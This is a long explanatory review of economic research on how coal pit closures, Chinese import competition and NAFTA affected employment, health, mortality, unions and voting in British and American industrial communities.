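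When mining's share of jobs in neighboring counties fell by one percentage point, life expectancy in a county fell by about 0.10 years (five weeks) at first and 0.16 years (eight weeks) in the long run. When miners in neighboring counties each worked 1,000 fewer hours a year, life expectancy in the county rose by a similar amount. The effect of mining's share of jobs was concentrated in Appalachia, an eastern US region where coal has long been a major employer.

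The evidence on production is weaker. In Appalachia, life expectancy fell in counties whose neighbors produced more coal, but the researchers did not find a clear improvement when production fell. The American Geophysical Union's magazine Eos reported that life expectancy rose as production declined, which goes further than the study did.

The exact numbers may not be reliable. A county's life expectancy changed with mining jobs in neighboring counties, but changes in its own mining jobs had no clear effect. Thombs and colleagues point out that miners often live in one county and work in another, but that would not explain why the local effect is so small. Their model also links a rising share of college graduates to falling life expectancy, which is hard to believe. Still, the findings on jobs and hours fit the British evidence that closing a mine can benefit people's lungs while harming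 their health in other ways.

### Trust and voting

Miners used to take part in politics in large numbers. In 1968, while Labour was in government, a group from South Wales stormed the floor of the party's annual conference to protest against pit closures. People in the coalfields today are unusually disengaged from politics.

In *The Shadow of the Pithead*, Abreu and Jones (2021) used an annual survey of nearly 40,000 households from 2009 to 2019. They defined coalfield areas as places near coal deposits where at least 10 percent of men had worked in energy or water in 1981. They matched residents of these areas with people elsewhere of similar age, education, housing and income who lived in equally deprived neighborhoods of the same nation.

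Coalfield residents were less likely than people elsewhere to think that democracy works well, to see voting as a civic duty, or to say they intended to vote. They felt less informed about politics and less qualified to take part in it, and they were more likely to say that public officials don't care about people like them. They also had worse mental health and trusted strangers less. Their sense of belonging to their neighborhood was no stronger than that of people elsewhere, contrary to the popular image of mining towns.

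Despite their distrust, people in the former coalfields were less likely to support populist right parties than the similar people they were matched with, and only slightly more likely to favor leaving the European Union. Abreu and Jones conclude that the left may have lost these voters to "apathy and cynicism" rather than to a rival party.

Interest in politics rose in the coalfields around the 2016 referendum on EU membership, and more people felt that they understood politics and that voting was worthwhile. But the same happened elsewhere, and by 2017–19 the gap between coalfield residents and their matches elsewhere had widened slightly again. Abreu and Jones suggest that the campaign addressed grievances neglected in ordinary politics. The voting system may also have contributed, because many coalfield constituencies had been safe Labour seats for decades. A vote there rarely affected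 the result of a general election, whereas every vote in the referendum counted equally.

The survey ended before the general election of December 2019, when the Conservatives won former mining seats such as Bolsover and Blyth Valley that Labour had held for generations. Politicians of both parties then had a reason to compete for these places, so the coalfields may have gained some leverage even though many residents had given up on politics.

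It's hard to say how much of this disengagement comes from the closures. The survey began long after the pits closed, so the researchers could compare coalfields with other poor places but not with the same coalfields before the closures. Most of the people surveyed were never miners. The researchers also mention the bitterness of the 1984–85 strike, when Thatcher's government treated the miners as an enemy within, and the many failed attempts by outsiders to revive the coalfields. Government cuts after 2011 also took more from these areas, an average of £528 per person a year compared with £459 elsewhere.

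### What regeneration achieved

For decades, British governments and local councils have paid to clear old mines, build roads and industrial estates, retrain workers and support small businesses. The European Union also contributed. The physical cleanup largely succeeded. Most colliery sites have gone, and grass covers the waste heaps.

The number of employees in the coalfields also grew by 220,000 between 2012 and 2022, according to Fothergill and colleagues, which is more than the number of coal jobs lost since the strike. Perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 of these are self-employed people reclassified as employees after a tax change. The population has grown too, partly through immigration, and more women now look for paid work. In 2022 the coalfields had 57 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, up from 50 a decade earlier, compared with an average of 75 for Britain. About 350,000 more people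 commute out of the coalfields than into them.

Warehouses account for nearly 30 percent of the growth. Warehouses and wholesalers together employ 176,000 people, almost as many as the coal industry did just before the strike. In 2024 the researchers saw little sign that automation was reducing that number. Many of the warehouses stand on former colliery sites near highways in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Nottinghamshire. South Wales lost warehouse jobs over the same decade.

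These jobs have not restored the bargaining power that miners had. Warehouse workers usually have little or no union representation, and many of the jobs are low-paid and physically hard, with irregular shifts. Older and less healthy residents often avoid them, and employers have hired young migrants instead. Across the coalfields, full-time workers earn 6 to 7 percent less per hour than the national average.

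Average figures for the coalfields also hide how badly some villages are still doing. The table gives 2021 census figures for work and health and 2023 figures for benefits.

| | Grimethorpe, Yorkshire | Easington, Durham | Maerdy, South Wales | Aylesham, Kent | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age adults with a job | 65% | 68% | 53% | 76% | 71% |
| Working-age adults on out-of-work benefits | 23% | 27% | 38% | 14% | 13% |
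| Residents in bad or very bad health | 13% | 10% | 18% | 6% | 5% |

These comparisons don't show how much the spending helped, because nobody knows how the same places would have done without it. Some of the warehouses would probably have come anyway, given the cheap land and good roads. Other policies also took money out of the coalfields while the regeneration programs were running. The Regional Studies Association's *Labour not learning from its mistakes* (2025) argues that cuts in public spending since 1984 have hit these areas disproportionately hard.

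The contrast between Grimethorpe and Aylesham suggests that new buildings and roads are not enough for recovery. Grimethorpe got better road links and new industrial estates, including one on the site of its pit, but almost a quarter of its working-age adults are on out-of-work benefits. Aylesham's colliery site is still derelict, yet a larger share of its adults have jobs than nationally. Aylesham had some well-regarded community projects and new business units, but Fothergill and colleagues think it recovered mainly because the Kent coalfield was small. People there could find work in neighboring towns, while in Yorkshire, Durham and South Wales the neighboring towns were losing their pits too.

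## American factory towns and imports from China

The American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s had worked for thousands of private companies whose customers had begun buying the same goods from China. They had no single opponent to pressure, unlike British miners, who knew the government was closing their pits and for a while could make it back down. A strike at a factory that was already losing orders would probably have sent more orders abroad.

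China's export growth resulted from economic reforms that began in the late 1970s, when the government started to give up central planning. More than 150 million people left the countryside for the cities, Chinese factories gained access to foreign technology and parts, and multinational companies set up plants. The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000. The next year China joined the World Trade Organization, whose members grant one another their ordinary tariff rates. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor and colleagues calculate that Chinese goods rose from 0.6 percent of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007.

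Labor-intensive industries suffered most. By 2007 China supplied more than 40 percent of American imports of luggage, toys, and rubber and plastic footwear, and more than 30 percent in 28 other industries, including clothing, textiles and furniture. Many towns depended on just one of these industries. Martinsville, Virginia, had called itself the sweatshirt capital of the world, and High Point, North Carolina, the furniture capital, according to the Harvard Kennedy School.

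### Lost jobs and public benefits

Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that for every additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the number of factory workers fell by 4.2 percent and the share of working-age adults with any job fell by 0.77 percentage points. After 2000, the median commuting zone's exposure grew by about $2,000 per worker. Unemployment accounted for about a quarter of the drop in the share with jobs. The rest came from people who had stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate left out most of the job loss, as it did in the British coalfields. The employment rate fell by 1.11 points among people who had never been to college and by 0.42 points among those who had.

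Few people seem to have moved away. The estimated change in the working-age population was close to zero, although the margin of error was wide enough to include a gain or loss of more than one percent. The economists argue that they would have detected an outflow comparable in size to the job losses.

Public benefits replaced little of the lost income. For each $1,000 of exposure, annual wages fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while benefits of all kinds rose by about $58 per resident. Residents include children and retired people, so the increase comes to roughly $80 per working-age adult, or about a seventh of the lost wages. Nearly a third of the extra benefits were medical care rather than cash.

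Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal program for people who lose their jobs to imports, contributed only 23 cents of the $58. Disability insurance, which is meant for people too sick to work, contributed $8.40. About one in ten of the people who lost employment went onto disability insurance, and most people who go onto it stay until they retire or die.

Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, a 2025 essay by the same three economists, reports that children in exposed areas became more likely to live in poor, single-parent households and that more working-age adults died of drug overdoses. For the change in households, it cites the economists' earlier finding that poorer job prospects made young men less attractive as husbands.

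### Why people did not find other work

Laid-off workers had trouble finding other work in the same town partly because the rest of the local economy depended on factory wages. When a furniture plant closed, its workers spent less in shops and restaurants, and some of them began competing for jobs there. Wages outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8 percent per $1,000 of exposure. Average factory wages did not clearly change, perhaps because the most productive workers had kept their jobs.

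The share of adults without any college education who worked outside manufacturing also fell, by half a percentage point. Shops had probably lost customers, because competition from former factory workers could by itself explain the lower pay but would not make shops hire fewer people. Local governments also collected less in taxes and cut services, which may have made exposed towns less attractive to new employers.

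*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) suggests that falling house prices strengthened the incentive to stay, but does not test the idea. When wages in a town fall, houses there lose value, so an owner who sells has less money to put toward a home somewhere more prosperous, while anyone who stays has cheaper housing. This does not explain why white men accounted for the entire increase in staying among factory workers, since cheap housing should have affected other people as well.

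Equitable Growth lists other possible reasons people stayed, including family ties, attachment to a place, public benefits and a lack of money to move. Similar towns were losing jobs at the same time. A laid-off furniture worker's experience was worth most in another furniture town, which was probably a bad place to look for work. Former miners in Yorkshire and Durham had the same problem.

The evidence that skills did not transfer is less direct. Companies hurt by imports often cut jobs in one place and added other kinds of jobs elsewhere. According to research that Equitable Growth cites, these changes within companies accounted for 40 percent of the shift from manufacturing to other work. The cuts were largely in production, in low-wage parts of the South where fewer people had degrees, while the new jobs were in design, management and marketing, in richer and better-educated areas. The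 companies mostly did not fill the new jobs with the workers they had laid off.

### Places recovered more than people did

The growth of Chinese imports leveled off around 2010, but a 2021 paper by Autor and colleagues found that exposed areas still had fewer factory jobs, lower employment rates and lower incomes in 2019. *Places versus people* used Census Bureau records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019, and found that the exposed areas had eventually gained more jobs than they lost, which economists had not expected.

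The table compares more exposed places with less exposed ones. Each number is the difference associated with one standard deviation of exposure, a common measure of how much places vary. More than a third of factory workers lived in places with at least that much exposure.

| Effect in percentage points | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
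| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The first three rows give jobs as a share of the working-age population in 2000, while the last row uses the population at the time. The last row's 2019 figure is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so the employment rate may have recovered more than the table shows.

A place can gain jobs while its employment rate falls if its working-age population grows faster than its number of jobs. If a town with 1,000 working-age adults, 700 of them employed, gains 21 jobs and 50 adults, its employment rate drops from 70 percent to just under 69. Those changes are close to the study's estimates for an exposed area relative to others.

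More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Women accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net growth. Many of the new workers had been children in 2000 or were immigrants starting their first American job, and US-born Hispanic workers were heavily represented. About 60 percent of the net growth was in jobs that paid bottom-third wages. The factories had paid much better. In 2000, 43 percent of factory workers without a four-year degree earned top-third wages nationally, compared with 23 percent of similar workers in other industries.

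Autor and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the growth. As former factory workers retired, Social Security and Medicare brought federal money into their towns and created demand for doctors and nursing homes. Younger people came to fill the new health care jobs, and their children needed schools. If this is right, much of the recovery came from spending on the support and care of retired factory workers.

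People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 benefited much less. By 2019, the share of them who had moved into other kinds of local work was 2.5 percentage points higher in exposed places than elsewhere, but they filled only around a tenth of the additional jobs. The share working in a different commuting zone was 1.6 points lower. Their overall employment rate was nearly a point lower in 2010 and had mostly caught up by 2019, but more of them worked in low-paying industries.

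Losses varied with what people had earned at the start:

- Among factory workers in the bottom third of national earnings, employment fell sharply, mainly because fewer of them went on to get top-third jobs.
- Workers in the middle third were also less likely to reach the top third and more likely to fall into the bottom third. Even those who stayed in manufacturing in the same area missed out on higher pay.
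- Employment in the top third dipped during the first decade but had nearly recovered by 2019, as these workers found well-paid jobs again.

These averages include everyone who had a factory job in 2000, and most of those people stayed in manufacturing until they retired. The losses of those who were laid off must have been larger. Young people were also affected without losing a job. Fewer of them started factory work, which accounted for 56 percent of the decline in manufacturing employment.

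### How many jobs did the country lose?

The often-quoted estimate of 2.0 to 2.4 million lost jobs comes from Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*. They first compared manufacturing industries that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less, and calculated that American factories would have lost 560,000 fewer jobs by 2011 if Chinese imports had stopped gaining market share after 1999. That is about a tenth of the actual decline, from 17.2 million jobs to 11.4 million.

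Suppliers lost orders too. Iron ore mines, for example, sell 83 percent of their output to manufacturers. Counting every link in these supply chains raised the estimate to 985,000 jobs lost in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. This estimate still leaves out the jobs that can be created when workers and capital move into growing industries, and the jobs lost when people whose incomes have fallen spend less.

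To capture the effects of both lower spending and new hiring, Acemoglu and colleagues compared commuting zones and estimated that 2.4 million jobs were lost. They found no clear growth in local industries that did not compete with China, so they concluded that the fall in spending had outweighed any new hiring. They acknowledge that comparing local areas misses jobs created elsewhere in the country, which is the main gap in the 2.4 million estimate.

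In *The Real Story of the China Shock* (2025), economists James Heckman and Hanming Fang argue that jobs mostly moved, with factory areas in the Midwest and South losing them while service jobs grew in the Northeast and on the West Coast. Cheaper imports reduced costs for businesses, which could then expand, and left consumers with more to spend. Heckman and Fang cite research that accounts for supply chains and finds that total employment rose slightly between 2000 and 2007, with an average gain of 1.27 percent in exposed regions. In *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It*, Pethokoukis (2025) reports that they also attribute most of the lost factory jobs to automation.

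Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu estimated that import competition eliminated 533,000 jobs between 1999 and 2011 and that exports added 411,000, according to *Learning the Right Lessons from the China Shock* from AEI, a think tank that favors free trade. For 1991 to 2011, they found a net gain of 379,000 jobs. Counting exports helps measure how trade as a whole affected employment, but it is less useful for isolating the effect of Chinese imports, because American companies would have sold many of those exports anyway.

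The same three economists also argued that the original local results were distorted because the analysis left out the housing boom. Dorn and Hanson (2017) replied in *Response to Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma, and Yuan Xu's Comment* that imports had themselves affected local house prices. When they used only changes in house prices that plausibly had other causes, their main results barely changed.

Estimates of the national total depend on how easily people in the model can change jobs and move. Lorenzo Caliendo and colleagues attribute 16 percent of lost manufacturing jobs to China but find that total employment rose, according to a post by the economist Joseph Steinberg reproduced on the Japanese blog himaginary (2025). *Places versus people* cites this model as one that emphasizes movement between places, but reports data that do not support that emphasis. Those data are a reason to doubt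 models in which displaced workers leave for the places that are hiring, though they don't prove that the country lost jobs overall.

The two sides disagree less about who lost. Heckman and Fang accept that factory workers often struggled and that many stayed put, and they call the tragedy "largely local". Autor and colleagues accepted in 2021 that trade with China had made the country as a whole slightly better off. But even when they used high estimates of what consumers had saved, average real incomes appeared to have fallen in a substantial fraction of commuting zones. A laid-off worker in Martinsville who wasn't going to move could buy cheaper shoes but got little benefit from new jobs in Seattle.

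### Elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared congressional and presidential election results between 2000 and 2016 in places with more and less exposure to Chinese imports, in *Importing Political Polarization*. As in their work on jobs, they used only the part of import growth that they could trace to changes in China. The sample covered 432 congressional districts, according to Benevit, in *What are the political consequences of the growing exposure to imports*.

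Areas exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect conservative Republicans if they had a white majority, while those where most residents belonged to racial or ethnic minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Autor and colleagues found that moderate Democrats lost ground in both. In presidential elections, more exposed counties shifted toward the Republican candidate.

Imports therefore did not push all voters in one direction. White and Black machinists who lost similar jobs may have blamed different people, or different parties may have competed for their support. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations because they describe districts, not individuals. The economists call their evidence "strong though not definitive". The shift began before Donald Trump ran for president, which makes it harder to attribute to him alone.

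Voters in communities exposed to Chinese imports had enough leverage to change national trade policy. In 2018 and 2019 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on imports, partly with the stated aim of bringing back factory jobs. According to Equitable Growth, the jobs did not appear and consumer prices rose, but voters in the places the tariffs protected became more likely to support Trump in 2020.

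### Unions

Ahlquist and Downey (2023), in *The Effects of Import Competition on Unionization*, found that Chinese imports only modestly reduced union membership within manufacturing, which had been one of the strongholds of American unions. Unionized companies tended to make higher-quality goods, so they competed less directly with Chinese factories. Companies in right-to-work states, where unions cannot require the workers they represent to pay fees, faced more competition from cheap Chinese goods.

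Outside manufacturing, import competition raised union membership. Women without much schooling moved from retail into health care and education, where unions are stronger. In a 2019 draft, *Import Exposure and Unionization in the United States*, Ahlquist and Downey describe this as a change within households, as the spouses and children of affected workers took these jobs. They calculate that Chinese imports prevented 26 percent of the fall in union density that would otherwise have happened.

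*A Comment on "The Effects of Import Competition on Unionization"*, by Kutam and Roth, reproduces the original paper's main results. When Kutam and Roth measured the decline in unionization within manufacturing proportionally, imports explained more of it than in the original paper.

The number of certification elections, in which workers vote on whether to form a union, fell faster after 2000. *Trade Competition and the Decline in Union Organizing* attributes nearly all of that acceleration to Chinese imports. Workers in industries that competed with China had less to gain from a union because their employers could not afford to pay much more. Workers in other industries in the same areas also organized less, because with fewer jobs nearby they had more to lose if they were fired.

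Both findings can be true. When a woman leaves a shop job for one at a unionized hospital, union density rises even though nobody has organized a new workplace. She may also gain bargaining power, but her husband does not regain what he lost. Union density can therefore remain stable while workers in most other companies become more afraid to confront their employers.

Weaker unions may also have made it harder to win help from the government. Becher and Stegmueller (2025), in *Global Competition, Local Unions, and Political Representation*, found that import competition reduced union membership in congressional districts. This seems to conflict with the growth in membership that Ahlquist and Downey found outside manufacturing, though the two studies use different areas and methods. Where unions were weaker, members of Congress were less likely to support compensation for people hurt by trade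 or to oppose further trade liberalization. Weaker unions accounted for a large part of the total effect of imports on how members voted. Becher and Stegmueller think this helps explain why compensation remained so limited as foreign competition grew.

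## NAFTA and deaths in American manufacturing areas

Many American factory towns had begun losing work to Mexico before Chinese imports surged. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect on January 1, 1994, and removed nearly all tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico over the next ten to fifteen years. American trade with Canada was already mostly tariff-free, so for the United States, NAFTA mainly made trade with Mexico easier. Economists expected a small benefit because trade with Mexico equaled only about 1.4 percent of the American economy. Later research found that wages and employment fell in the areas most exposed to Mexican competition, and that voters there moved away from the Democratic Party.

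In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) found that people in those areas also died sooner. They combined records of every American death with employment data for 722 commuting zones from 1986 to 2008. They estimate that the loss from these deaths exceeded the entire economic gain that an earlier study had attributed to NAFTA.

### Exposure to Mexican competition

The researchers calculated each area's exposure much as economists had done for Chinese imports, but they used tariffs and Mexico's export strengths instead of the actual growth in imports:

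*exposure of a place = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 1980 × Mexico's relative strength in that industry × US tariff on Mexican goods in 1990)*

Mexico's relative strength in an industry is its share of the world's exports in that industry divided by its share of all exports, leaving out sales to the United States. If Mexico supplied 3 percent of clothing exports and 1.5 percent of exports overall, its strength in clothing would be 2. If the tariff on clothing were 10 percent, a town with a fifth of its jobs in clothing would have an exposure of 0.2 × 2 × 0.10, or 0.04. A town with the same share of its jobs in an industry where Mexico's strength was 0.5 and the tariff was 2 percent would have an exposure of 0.002, one-twentieth as much.

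The researchers then rescaled the measure so that one unit is the difference in average exposure between the most exposed quarter of the country and the least exposed quarter. On this scale, average exposure was 0.35. The Southeast and parts of the Midwest, such as Michigan, were highly exposed, while most of the mountain states were not.

Death rates in the most exposed areas were already high before NAFTA, so Finkelstein and colleagues compared changes in death rates rather than their levels. They compared areas in the same broad region that had similar shares of manufacturing jobs but made different goods. Death rates in more and less exposed areas moved together from 1986 to 1993 and diverged only after the agreement took effect, which suggests that the comparison is fair.

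Between 1994 and 2008, age-adjusted annual mortality rose by 1.9 percent more in the most exposed quarter of areas than in the least exposed quarter. Multiplying this difference by 0.35 gives an increase of 0.68 percent at average exposure, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 1.1 percent.

An imaginary area with 500,000 people and average exposure would have 4,650 deaths a year at the average 1993 death rate of 930 per 100,000. An increase of 0.68 percent would add about 32 deaths a year, or roughly 470 over fifteen years. The effect grew as tariffs fell and factories shed workers, so there would be about 17 extra deaths a year until 2000 and 44 a year after that.

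If 380,000 of the same area's residents were 16 or older, the study's employment estimates imply that about 1,650 fewer of them had jobs in a typical year. That is one extra death over the whole period for every three or four fewer people employed. This ratio is more plausible than it may seem, because many more people lose a job than the employment rate suggests, and most of them find another. Many of the people who died had also probably never worked in a factory.

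The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version of the analysis | Increase in mortality, most exposed quarter compared with least |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9% |
| Allowing for Chinese imports | 1.8% |
| Allowing for early marketing of the opioid OxyContin | 1.9% |
| Counties instead of commuting zones | 1.1% |
| Closer matching on manufacturing share | 1.1% |
| South only | 0.9% |

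They describe most of these results as similar to the main one. But the last three are only about half as large, and would mean 15 to 18 extra deaths a year in the imaginary area instead of 32. All six are statistically significant, so the evidence that mortality rose is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 0.68 percent.

The economist Donald Boudreaux doubts that NAFTA was responsible. In *Did NAFTA Kill People?* (2026), he points out that American factories eliminated jobs at a rate of 1.6 percent a month between 1958 and 1980, compared with 1.3 percent in NAFTA's first fifteen years. Yet life expectancy rose from 69.5 to 73.0 years in the earlier period. This is weak evidence against a study that compares places in the same years, because better medicine and other national changes can raise life expectancy across the country even while layoffs shorten some lives. His figures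 also don't subtract new factory jobs, which matters because a laid-off worker is better off if another factory is hiring.

### Who died, and of what

The next table breaks down the comparison between the most and least exposed quarters of the country by sex and age when NAFTA began.

| Age in 1994 | Increase in mortality, men | Increase in mortality, women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 4.5% | 8.2% |
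| 25–44 | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| 45–64 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Men aged 25 to 44 had the largest percentage increase in mortality and lost the most jobs, which suggests that losing work was part of the cause. However, the increase was nearly as large among women and girls under 25, many of whom were children when NAFTA took effect. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that young people suffered because their households had less money.

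People who were 65 or over in 1994 accounted for about half of the extra deaths, and men aged 25 to 64 for about a third. Older people die at much higher rates, so even a small percentage increase among them means many deaths. Women, mostly widows, accounted for three-quarters of the extra deaths among the elderly. Widows tend to depend more than married women on money from their children and grandchildren, who may have had less to give after losing their jobs. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and Chicago Booth's *Free Trade May Have Cost American Lives as Well as Jobs* presents it as speculation.

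Deaths from a wide range of causes rose. Deaths from infectious disease increased the most, by about 11 percent, and cancer deaths rose by 2 percent. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease, the most common cause, showed no clear increase. Deaths of despair rose by 4.6 percent, with clear increases in drug deaths and suicides, but they were a very small share of all deaths. In surveys, people in exposed areas became more likely to smoke, to describe their health as fair or poor, and to say that their health limited their activities.

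### Weighing deaths against economic gains

The economic gain that Finkelstein and colleagues used for comparison is small. An earlier model had estimated that NAFTA raised Americans' real wages by 0.11 percent. To weigh this against the deaths, the researchers expressed both as a percentage of what a person spends:

*net effect = economic gain + change in life expectancy × (value of a year of life + 1)*

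The value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's spending, and 1 is added to that multiple because of an assumption about how quickly extra spending loses its value to a person. NAFTA cut a 45-year-old man's remaining life expectancy by an estimated 0.093 percent, or about ten days on average. If a year of life is worth five years' spending, that loss is equivalent to 0.093 × 6, or 0.56 percent of his spending. Subtracting the 0.11 percent gain leaves a net loss of 0.45 percent. If a year of life is worth only two years' spending, the net loss is 0.17 percent.

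Averaged across the population, the net loss was 0.47 percent with the higher value of life and 0.18 percent with the lower one, though women aged 25 gained slightly with either value. The smaller mortality estimates from the earlier table would roughly halve the loss from the deaths, but on average that loss would still exceed the gain.

The result depends heavily on the 0.11 percent figure, which may leave out benefits such as new technology and more productive companies. Finkelstein and colleagues also built their national total from differences between places, a weakness shared by the estimate of 2.4 million jobs lost to China. They call the calculation "highly stylized" and do not offer it as a verdict on NAFTA. They have since revised the paper, and the new abstract omits this comparison.

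*NAFTA and Mortality* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, objects that the study measures only competition from Mexican imports, while NAFTA also increased American exports and lowered prices. The wage estimate of 0.11 percent accounts for prices, so the calculation covers part of what the post says is missing. The calculation does not count any benefits to Mexicans, whose factories gained work. The post also suggests checking whether deaths rose in the Canadian regions that competed with Mexico. If they did not, the American deaths may have been due more to how little the United States did for displaced workers than to the imports themselves.

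### Why recessions seem to save lives

Earlier research had left economists with a puzzle. Several studies had found that people die sooner when factories close or imports take their work:

- In 2009 Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter published a study of men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 1986. Losing the job raised their odds of dying by 7 to 17 percent over the following decades.
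- Pierce and Schott (2016), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, found more suicides and related deaths in counties exposed to Chinese imports, especially among white men, but fewer fatal heart attacks.
- In 2019 Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported that Chinese competition raised the death rate of young men relative to young women.

Yet many studies had found that death rates fall during recessions, when far more people lose their jobs. The most detailed evidence comes from the Great Recession of 2007–09. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) found that for each percentage point by which an area's unemployment rate rose, its mortality fell by 0.5 percent. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies that the annual death rate fell by 2.3 percent, and the reduction lasted at least ten years. Of more than 300 experts the researchers surveyed,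 half predicted that the recession would increase mortality, and only 27 percent predicted a decrease.

About three-quarters of the people whose deaths the recession prevented or delayed were 65 or over. Few of them had a job to lose, so the benefit probably came from changes in their surroundings. Air pollution fell as economic activity slowed, which could explain between a fifth and all of the reduction in deaths. The researchers found little evidence for another popular theory, that people with more free time look after themselves better.

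*Trading Goods for Lives* compares recessions and trade shocks using the same measure, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job. The last column of the table gives the change in mortality for each one-percentage-point fall in that share.

| Source of the fall in employment | Share of the fall that was in manufacturing | Change in mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ups and downs, 1986–2008 | 33% | −0.35% |
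| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |
| NAFTA | 82% | +1.4% |
| Chinese imports | 91% | +1.5% |

A one-point fall in employment raised mortality by about 1.5 percent when trade caused it, and lowered mortality by about 0.5 percent when a recession did. The two trade estimates have wide margins of error, from roughly 0.3 percent to more than 2.5 percent, so their close agreement is partly luck. But both clearly differ from the recession estimates.

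The researchers also used the NAFTA result to estimate the risk of death for someone who loses a job. An earlier estimate suggested that employment falls by one person for every ten who are laid off, so they multiplied 1.5 percent by ten to get 15 percent, which is within the range that Sullivan and von Wachter found. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that all of the extra deaths were among laid-off workers. About half were among people who had already reached 65 when NAFTA began.

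The table suggests that manufacturing explains the puzzle, but trade shocks and recessions also differ in other ways. The researchers therefore compared areas during the Great Recession by the share of lost jobs that were in manufacturing. Mortality rose by 1.4 percent when manufacturing employment fell by one percent of the population, and fell by 1.1 percent when employment in other industries fell by the same amount. On these figures, the two effects would cancel out if a little over 40 percent of a downturn's job losses were in manufacturing.

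They then used the recession data to predict how a recession with the same mix of job losses as a trade shock would affect mortality. For NAFTA's mix, they predicted a 1.1 percent rise in mortality per point of lost employment, compared with the 1.4 percent they had estimated directly. For Chinese imports, the prediction was 1.4 percent and the direct estimate was 1.5 percent. This is the best evidence in the paper that the kind of job matters, because the predictions used no data on deaths from the trade shocks.

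### Why losing factory jobs might be more harmful

Nobody has established why losing factory jobs raises mortality while losing other jobs lowers it. *Trading Goods for Lives* (2026), a summary from BFI, a research institute at the University of Chicago, describes two explanations and calls both speculative.

One possible explanation is that manufacturing employs many men aged 25 to 44, who may be harmed more than others by losing work. The researchers' results from the Great Recession count against this. Mortality rose when factories cut jobs held by women and older men, and fell when other industries cut jobs held by men aged 25 to 44.

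The other explanation is that factory workers have more to lose. Factory jobs tend to be better paid, more unionized and longer-lasting than other jobs, so workers who lose one are likely to end up in a much worse job. This explanation fits the large earnings losses of former factory workers in Pennsylvania and Germany, but the researchers did not test whether those losses caused the deaths. If the losses did cause them, the workers who had gained the most from their bargaining power would be at the greatest risk of dying after they lost that power.

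Another possibility is that factory jobs are less likely to come back. A restaurant that closes in a recession may reopen or be replaced, but a furniture plant that loses its customers to Mexico usually stays shut. If mortality rises because the job losses are permanent, a lasting loss of office or service jobs could raise it too, and evidence from recessions would not show this.

Cleaner air does not explain the puzzle, because closing a factory should reduce pollution at least as much as closing an office. The researchers found no sign that NAFTA affected pollution, but they had complete data for only 234 counties, with about 40 percent of the population. In the British coalfields, the end of dangerous work probably saved lives, although unemployment did harm.

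### Drugs or economic decline?

The idea that economic decline causes "deaths of despair" from drugs, alcohol and suicide draws heavily on the work of Anne Case and Angus Deaton. In 2015 they reported that death rates were rising among middle-aged white Americans. They later attributed deaths of despair mainly to economic and social decline that had built up over many years, but accepted that the spread of opioids had made the problem worse.

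The evidence on whether NAFTA increased these deaths is mixed. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026), in *The Silk Road of Ashes*, compared areas with high and low exposure and found a 2.1 percent rise in mortality among people aged 25 to 55. They calculated that this would mean a rise of about 7.3 percent among people who had lost their jobs. Their possible explanations include lower income and wealth, more disability and worse health insurance, but Finkelstein and colleagues found no overall change in insurance coverage.

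University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trade shocks and rising deaths* appears to summarize the same research. It lists infectious disease, cancer, heart disease and suicide among the causes of death that increased, but says that deaths of despair did not increase. This is hard to interpret because suicide is normally counted as a death of despair. Finkelstein and colleagues found that deaths of despair increased. Both accounts report more deaths from infectious disease and cancer, so NAFTA may have shortened lives even if it had no effect on overdoses.

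The link to overdoses is clearer for Chinese imports. According to *Deaths of Despair*, a research review, Pierce and Schott's final 2020 paper found 2 to 3 more fatal overdoses per 100,000 people in exposed areas, even after accounting for state opioid laws. The increase occurred only among white people.

The economist Christopher Ruhm argues that the supply of drugs matters more to drug deaths than the economy does. The Center for Retirement Research's *What's Causing the Epidemic in Drug-Related Deaths among Whites?* explains that overdoses also surged in places that were not in economic decline. Black Americans often faced worse economic conditions than white Americans, yet drug deaths rose more among whites.

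Local unemployment does have some effect on overdose deaths. Hollingsworth, Ruhm and Simon (2017), in *Macroeconomic Conditions and Opioid Abuse*, found that when a county's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, its opioid death rate rose by 3.6 percent. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites a similar figure of 4.6 percent for overdose deaths. If the first estimate held for a rise in unemployment as large as the Great Recession's, opioid deaths would increase by about 17 percent. However, *Lives versus Livelihoods* found that no cause of death clearly increased during that recession, and that suicides fell.

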